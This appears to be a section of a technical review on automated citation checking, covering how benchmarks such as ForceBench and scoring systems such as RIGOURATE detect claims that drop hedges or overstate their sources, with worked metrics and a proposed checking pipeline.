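Most citation checks test whether the cited source supports the claim. Under the AIS ("attributable to identified sources") framework, for example, a statement is attributable if readers can verify it against a source that the writer has identified. Checkers give each claim a label such as "supported", "partly supported" or "unsupported". A claim that has lost a hedge is on the right topic and mostly agrees with its source, so it can easily be labeled "supported" or "partly supported".

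*SemanticCite* (2025), which presents a citation-checking system, illustrates its middle category with the claim "Exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in cardiovascular disease risk". The source reports a reduction of "up to 50% in some studies, though results can vary". The claim is too certain, too general and too precise, but the label indicates only that something is missing. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also groups overstated strength with over-generalisation, and counts both as minor errors but a misreported number as a major one.

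The middle category, partial support, can be very large. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 real citations in AI answers to biomedical questions and found that the sources fully supported 37.4% of the claims and partially supported 46.7%. Those figures don't show how many claims had lost a hedge.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, come closer by recording why a quote doesn't fully support a claim. They had 14 models answer 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with a word-for-word quote after each claim. Of the 7,049 claims with a genuine quote, a model judge rated 3,145 as not fully supported (not counting two that their quotes contradicted). In 2,725 cases, the claim added a detail missing from the quote. In 293 cases (4.2% of all the quoted claims), the claim was stronger than the quote, for example with "should" changed to "must".

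The 4.2% figure is rough. A second judge, GPT-5 mini, found 196 such cases (2.8%), although the two judges largely agreed on how well the quotes supported the claims (κ = 0.79). Each claim received only one reason, so a claim that both added a detail and dropped a hedge may have counted only as an addition. And "should" and "must" differ in the force of a recommendation, which is not quite the same as certainty.

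### Comparing labels for claim strength

An earlier approach gives the source and the restatement a strength label each and compares the two. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, used four levels, illustrated here with invented examples:

| Level | Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | The drug is not linked to relapses |
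| 1 | Correlation | The drug is linked to fewer relapses |
| 2 | Conditional causation | The drug may reduce relapses |
| 3 | Causation | The drug reduces relapses |

A press release exaggerates if its main conclusion has a higher level than the abstract's, and it downplays if the level is lower. Wright and Augenstein applied this rule to 663 pairs of press releases and abstracts from the British press-release studies, using the original coders' labels. The press release exaggerated in 144 pairs, downplayed in 113 and matched the abstract in 406.

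They then tested two ways to automate the comparison. One model took both sentences and predicted the result directly. Another graded each sentence separately, and the rule compared the grades. Because labelled pairs were scarce, they also tried *pattern-exploiting training* (PET), in which the model labels text by filling in a blank. In "The reporters claims are …", for example, "mistaken" stands for exaggeration and "preliminary" for downplaying. Their own version, MT-PET, learns from both tasks at once. The table shows F-scores out of 100, averaged over the three outcomes.

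| Training method | Judging pairs (100 pairs) | Grading sentences (200 sentences) | Grading sentences (4,500 sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.1 | 49.0 | 58.7 |
| PET | 39.1 | 56.6 | 60.5 |
| MT-PET | 47.4 | 57.4 | 61.1 |

A program that always answered "same" would be right for 61% of the pairs but score only about 25 here, because it would get zero on the other two outcomes. So ordinary training on 100 pairs taught the model very little.

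Grading each sentence worked better, which seems to conflict with Belem and colleagues' finding that a judge does better when it compares two texts directly. But their judge was a large model that needed no training, while the pair model here was trained on only 100 examples. Grading also had an advantage because the correct answers came from comparing levels, and because two wrong grades can still give the right result. If the abstract is at level 1 and the press release at level 3, a model that grades them 0 and 2 gets both wrong but still correctly detects exaggeration.

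The models had most trouble telling level 2 ("may reduce") from level 3 ("reduces"). They did much better when the abstract reported only a correlation. A system with a respectable overall score could therefore be weakest at detecting dropped hedges.

The scale also doesn't capture some changes in certainty. "Might reduce" and "can reduce" are both level 2, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the level. Like the seven-level scale that Sumner and colleagues used, it mixes the kind of relationship with the writer's certainty about it.

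### Five ways to exceed a passage

Wang and colleagues separate these properties in ForceBench, a test for programs that judge citations. It has five dimensions, or *axes*:

| Axis | What the passage supports | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with a risk of disorders in the child | The drug results in that risk |
| Modality | Men may have been more susceptible to a plague | Men were more susceptible |
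| Scope | A trial's result for children with prolonged seizures | The same result for patients in general |
| Time | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019 | There are currently nine |
| Number | One Ebola case typically infects 1.5 to 2.0 others | One case infects 2.0 others |

Modality is the axis that corresponds to expressed certainty. Let *c*ᵢ be the strength of a claim on axis *i*, and *e*ᵢ the strength that the passage warrants. The claim is acceptable if

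*c*ᵢ ≤ *e*ᵢ on all five axes.

A claim fails if it exceeds the passage on any one axis, even if it is more cautious on another. This test does not catch deflation, where a claim is weaker than its source. For example, "The drug might conceivably reduce relapses" passes even when the source treats the effect as settled.

The same comparison can put two claims in order, but only sometimes. Take an invented passage, "In this trial the drug may have reduced relapses in adults", and three claims about the trial that differ only in modality and scope:

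| Claim | Modality | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| A. The drug may have reduced relapses in adults | Possible | Adults |
| B. The drug reduced relapses in adults | Definite | Adults |
| C. The drug may have reduced relapses in adults and children | Possible | Adults and children |

B is a stronger claim than A because it has the same scope and is more certain. B and C are not comparable, because B is more certain but C covers more people. Calling either one stronger would require deciding how much extra scope makes up for a given loss of certainty, and there is no obvious way to decide that. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave some pairs unranked a *partial order*.

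A checker can still compare claims with the passage. B and C both go beyond it, on different axes, and the checker can flag both without deciding which is worse. Values on a single axis can also be impossible to rank. For example, "children" and "adults with epilepsy" can't be ranked because neither group includes the other.

### Building the test pairs

Wang and colleagues avoided incomparable claims by changing one axis at a time. They took passages from existing collections of cited answers and drafted two claims for each, one that the passage supports and one that is stronger. Two research assistants independently reviewed all 433 drafts, with good agreement (κ = 0.78). They rejected a draft if, for instance, the passage already supported the stronger claim or the two claims differed in an unrelated fact. After they settled their disagreements, 283 drafts remained.

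The researchers then removed 52 surplus pairs about relation and two whose claims differed in more than strength, which left 229. The main test uses 198 of these, with 39 or 40 for each axis. The researchers looked for passages where overstatement would be easy to define, so the results are not estimates of how often real citations overstate their sources.

An evaluator gives each claim a support score, *s*, based on the same passage. The *monotonicity violation rate* (MVR) is the share of the *N* pairs in which the warranted claim does not score higher:

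MVR = (pairs with *s*(stronger) ≥ *s*(warranted)) / *N*.

*Force sensitivity* (FS) is the average margin between the two scores:

FS = (1/*N*) Σ [*s*(warranted) − *s*(stronger)].

A tie counts as a violation, because an evaluator that gives both claims the same score offers no reason to choose the warranted one. Here are four invented pairs:

| Pair | Warranted claim | Stronger claim | Margin | Violation? |
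|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Yes |

The violation rate is 50%, and the force sensitivity is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125.

### What the evaluators missed

Wang and colleagues used four models as judges: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. In the generic prompt, they asked whether the passage supports the claim, and scored "fully supported" as 1, "partially supported" as 0.5 and anything else as 0. In the strength prompts, they asked whether the passage warrants the claim as worded, and scored yes as 1 and no as 0.

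| Evaluator | Violation rate | Force sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a citation is present | 100% | 0 |
| Overlap of names and topics | 36.4% | 0.066 |
| Word overlap | 32.8% | 0.066 |
| Hand-built rule | 23.2% | 0.248 |
| Models, generic prompt | 47.2% | 0.333 |
| Models, irrelevant criteria | 50.9% | 0.480 |
| Models, strength prompt without the axes | 24.5% | 0.753 |
| Models, strength prompt with the axes | 24.5% | 0.754 |

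With the generic prompt, the models failed to prefer the warranted claim in almost half of the comparisons. Asking about strength halved the failures, whether or not the prompt named the five axes. The prompt with irrelevant criteria, such as fluency and source authority, used the same yes-or-no scoring but didn't help, so the scoring format can't explain the improvement. These results come from one run in May 2026, and newer models may do better.

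The hand-built rule starts from word overlap and subtracts points when a claim removes a visible limit, for example by changing "may" to "will" or a range to a single number. Its violation rate is low partly because Wang and colleagues wrote it with the same five axes in mind. Like a list of hedges, it would miss doubt that a source expresses without a familiar marker.

### Ties and coarse labels

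Nearly all of the remaining failures with the strength prompt were ties or unusable replies. Four judges and 198 pairs make 792 comparisons, of which 194 were violations and 598 were successes. Scores were either 0 or 1, so each success had a margin of 1, each tie or unusable reply a margin of 0, and each reversal a margin of −1. If *R* is the number of reversals, then

FS = (598 − *R*) / 792.

This would be 0.755 with no reversals. The reported 0.754 matches only *R* = 1, since 597 / 792 = 0.7538. The judges therefore preferred the stronger claim once, and the other 193 violations were ties or unusable replies.

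In a tie, the judge either accepted both claims, missing an overstatement, or rejected both, wrongly flagging the warranted claim. Both count as the same failure in the violation rate, although they would matter differently to someone using the checker. If all the replies were usable, each tie contains one wrong label and the reversal contains two, for a total of 195 wrong labels out of 1,584, or about 12%.

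Ties are common partly because the labels are coarse. Suppose a judge would give "The drug may reduce relapses" 95 points out of 100 for support and "The drug reduces relapses" 80. If every claim above 75 counts as "fully supported", both score 1 and the pair is a violation, even though the judge can tell the claims apart. A finer scale or a direct comparison would show the difference.

This also makes it misleading to compare the models' violation rates with word overlap's. Overlap scores can take many values and seldom tie, so random scores would put the warranted claim first half the time, giving a violation rate of 50%. An evaluator choosing at random among three equally likely scores would tie in a third of the pairs, which raises its violation rate to 67%. With two labels, random choices give a rate of at least 75%. The generic prompt's 47.2% is therefore further below its chance level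 than word overlap's 32.8% is. A developer who uses the labels as they are will still get ties.

### How the evaluators handle modality

Wang and colleagues plot the violation rates for each axis but give no figure for modality alone in the text. They report that models given the generic prompt had the least trouble with relation, where a change like "associated with" to "causes" is easy to see, and more trouble with modality, time and number.

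The published figures give an upper limit for the hand-built rule's failure rate on modality. Its overall rate of 23.2% means 46 failures in 198 pairs. It failed on 35.0% of the 40 number pairs (14) and 43.6% of the 39 time pairs (17), which leaves 15 failures among the 119 pairs for relation, modality and scope (12.6%). Even if all 15 were among the 39 modality pairs, the failure rate on modality would be 38%. Wang and colleagues note that the rule does well on modality when the hedge is visible, so the true rate is probably much lower.

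With only 39 modality pairs, even an exact failure rate would be an uncertain estimate. An evaluator that failed on 10 of them would have an observed failure rate of 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 41%. Measuring how well a checker detects dropped hedges requires a larger set of pairs that differ only in modality.

### A graded score for overstatement

A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how far a claim exceeds its evidence. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores overstatement from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated) by comparing claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in its main text, figures and tables.

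James and colleagues drew their data from 872 machine-learning papers with public peer reviews. Eight language models picked out more than 10,000 claims by majority vote, then selected the evidence for each. The same models scored every claim once from the paper alone and once with each review. Adding a review raised the score in 51.0% of cases and lowered it in 32.6%, with an average increase of only 0.028. The researchers used the average of all the scores as the reference for testing.

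To check the model scores, two evaluators with PhD-level expertise each rated only 30 claims on a five-point scale, and their scores agreed moderately with the model scores (α = 0.62). A system that matches the reference scores is therefore mainly reproducing other language models' ratings.

The best fine-tuned search model for finding evidence, by overall ranking, was an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Its top 20 results contained 48% of the supporting passages on average, up from 41% before fine-tuning. A test claim had about 23 supporting passages, counting figures and tables, so a system that returned only five would miss most of them. For a certainty check, it matters more that the models were told to find sentences that support the claim. A sentence such as "The effect disappeared in the larger dataset" might not qualify, even though it is the reason to hedge the claim.

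The best model for scoring claims was another fine-tuned version of Qwen3. Its *concordance correlation* with the reference scores was 0.58, up from 0.32 before fine-tuning. This measure equals 1 only when the two sets of scores are identical, and it drops if one set is consistently higher. The average error was 0.15, so a claim with a reference score of 0.4 might typically get 0.25 or 0.55. These scores could help an editor decide which claims to read first, but they are too imprecise to settle a dispute over one sentence.

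James and colleagues also reworded a claim from one paper while keeping the evidence fixed. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, and one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The system evidently responds to wording, but the test doesn't isolate certainty as a ForceBench pair does, because the two versions also make different claims. The first is that data points converge at the origin, and the second is that movement towards the origin is one of several processes.

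The score measures more than certainty mismatch, because its instructions tell the models to consider thin experiments and missing details as well as exaggerated wording. If an abstract and a results section both state "The method always works" after two experiments, the claim is overstated but equally certain in both places. The score also combines scope, certainty and causation into a single number, which requires an assumption about how much each counts relative to the others. ForceBench avoids that assumption.

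### Building a check from these parts

A working check has to split a text into claims, find the passage behind each one, compare their certainty and repair the wording. Suppose an answer reads "The drug reduces relapses and costs less than the older treatment", and the cited paper contains these sentences:

> In this small trial the drug may have reduced relapses. It costs less than the older treatment.

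The check should split the answer at "and", match each half to its own source sentence, and flag only the first half. A good repair would be "In a small trial, the drug may have reduced relapses, and it costs less than the older treatment."

Splitting can itself cause a mismatch. "The drug may reduce relapses and shorten hospital stays" could become "The drug may reduce relapses" and "The drug shortens hospital stays". The checker would then count the splitter's dropped hedge as the writer's error. *TriQua* (2026) offers a promising design, in which the prompt requires each basic fact to include its qualifiers. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) use a program to check that each piece makes one statement, that names and numbers survive, and that no piece repeats another, but a piece that had lost "may" could pass all three checks.

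Prompting the splitter with examples that keep their hedges may help. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) examined how several methods split two sentences and suggests that examples in a prompt influence the result more than the instructions do. The choice of splitter also affects any reported error rate. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites an average of 20.2 claims per biography with one method and 32.9 with another, so three inflated claims in a biography would give an error rate of about 15% with the first and 9% with the second. A developer should also measure how often the splitter drops hedges.

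To find the right passage, He and colleagues rewrite each claim before searching. They keep only the part that the citation covers, phrase it as a finding of "the study", and join its statements into one sentence. The system as a whole raised F-scores by an average of 12% for smaller classifiers and 10% for generative models, compared with the earlier method of searching with the original claim. But the rewriting also removes generalisations that it attributes to the citing author, so any overstatement in them goes unchecked. It would be safer to search with the rewritten claim, then check the original claim against the passage found.

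The passage also has to be long enough to include the support for the claim. In Zhang and colleagues' test, quotes from Claude Opus 5 fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. When a judge searched the sections the model had read for details missing from the quotes, the share rose to 85.1%, so most of the apparent failures were due to incomplete quotation. The search covered only those details, so it doesn't show how many of the claims stated more strongly than their quotes would also have been supported. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) likewise warns that cutting a passage off at a fixed length inflates the rate of unsupported claims severalfold. A longer passage can also reveal a caveat, so a certainty check should search for limitations as well as support.

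To compare a claim with its source passage, ForceBench favours asking whether the passage warrants the claim's exact wording. An entailment test is less suitable because it may accept a claim that drops a hedge. Belem and colleagues' pairwise judge would also catch claims that are less certain than their source. They validated the judge on sentences paired with rewrites, which doesn't show how it would handle a claim paired with a long passage that states the result twice with different certainty.

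An accurate check can still raise many false alarms. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 claims are inflated, close to Zhang and colleagues' 4.2%, and that the judge correctly labels 88% of the inflated claims and 88% of the sound ones, as the ForceBench arithmetic suggests. It would catch about 35 of the inflated claims but also flag about 115 of the 960 sound ones, so only 23% of its flags would be correct. Ordinary claims may be easier to judge than ForceBench's close pairs, which would raise that percentage.

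A stricter standard of proof doesn't necessarily make citation checks more accurate. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that stricter prompts caught more legal citations that did not support their statements but also rejected more valid ones. A threshold that works on easy cases may not work on hard ones. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness*, a threshold set to catch 90% of easy mismatches caught only 37% of harder, human-labelled ones.

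The repair step has the least supporting evidence. ForceBench includes a suggested repair for each overstatement, usually one that restores a missing qualifier, date or range, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether models can produce such repairs. A model that only has to pass the check could hedge everything, because no claim fails for being too weak. The revised sentence should therefore be checked against the source again, for both overstatement and understatement.

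A repair should also keep the claim's useful content. Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *STATEFUL DISCOVERY*, address a similar problem in automated data analysis by scoring a claim's support separately from its value. They count a claim as high quality only if it scores at least 4 out of 5 on both. Under a similar measure, changing "The drug reduces relapses" to "The trial studied a drug" would not count as a successful repair, although the source fully supports the new claim.

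### When people disagree about the right wording

One objection to any such check is that a passage rarely has a single correct restatement. One careful reader might summarise "The results point towards a benefit" as "The drug may help", and another as "The drug probably helps". Trained annotators disagree too. In the study by He and colleagues, agreement among the three experts was good (κ = 0.75) but not perfect, even though they had developed their guidelines over several rounds of practice.

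ForceBench needs less agreement than this, because both readers can reject "The drug certainly helps" without settling whether "may" or "probably" is better. But the assistants had to resolve or drop every unclear case, so the final pairs probably contain fewer disputes than ordinary text. A judge's score on these pairs may overstate how well the judge handles borderline wording.

A check could accept a range of wordings instead of one. Suppose several readers rate the certainty of a passage between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The check would accept a claim rated 0.55, flag one rated 0.9 as inflated and flag one rated 0.1 as deflated. It could send a claim rated 0.65 to a person for review. The range would be narrow for "The drug reduced relapses in all forty trials" and wide for "The results point towards a benefit". This method would need several ratings for each passage instead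 of a single label, but it would avoid treating a matter of taste as an error.

### When several sources support one claim

When a claim has several citations, the sources sometimes cover different parts of it. If one paper reports that a drug reduces relapses and another reports its price, a checker can join the two passages. Zhang and colleagues' judge does this by reading all the quotes attached to a claim at once. The system by He and colleagues checks one citation at a time, so it relies on the rewriting step to identify which part of the claim each source should support.

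Sources are harder to judge when several address the same point. Suppose a reader initially gives a drug even odds of working, and three small trials each report a result that is three times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. One trial raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Three independent trials raise them to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%. A writer could then defend "The drug probably reduces relapses", even if each paper uses only "may".

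If the three papers analysed the same patients, the probability would stay at 75%. A checker that compares wording can't detect this overlap, because the papers can look just like reports of three independent trials. It also can't detect whether the writer left out a fourth trial that found no effect.

The simplest remedy is for writers to show their reasoning. "Three small trials each suggest that the drug reduces relapses" is as certain as its sources, and a checker can verify it one paper at a time. "Taken together, these trials show that the drug probably works" is the writer's own conclusion, and the citations support only the evidence behind it. If a published review has already combined the trials, the writer can cite the review, and a checker can again compare the claim with a single passage.
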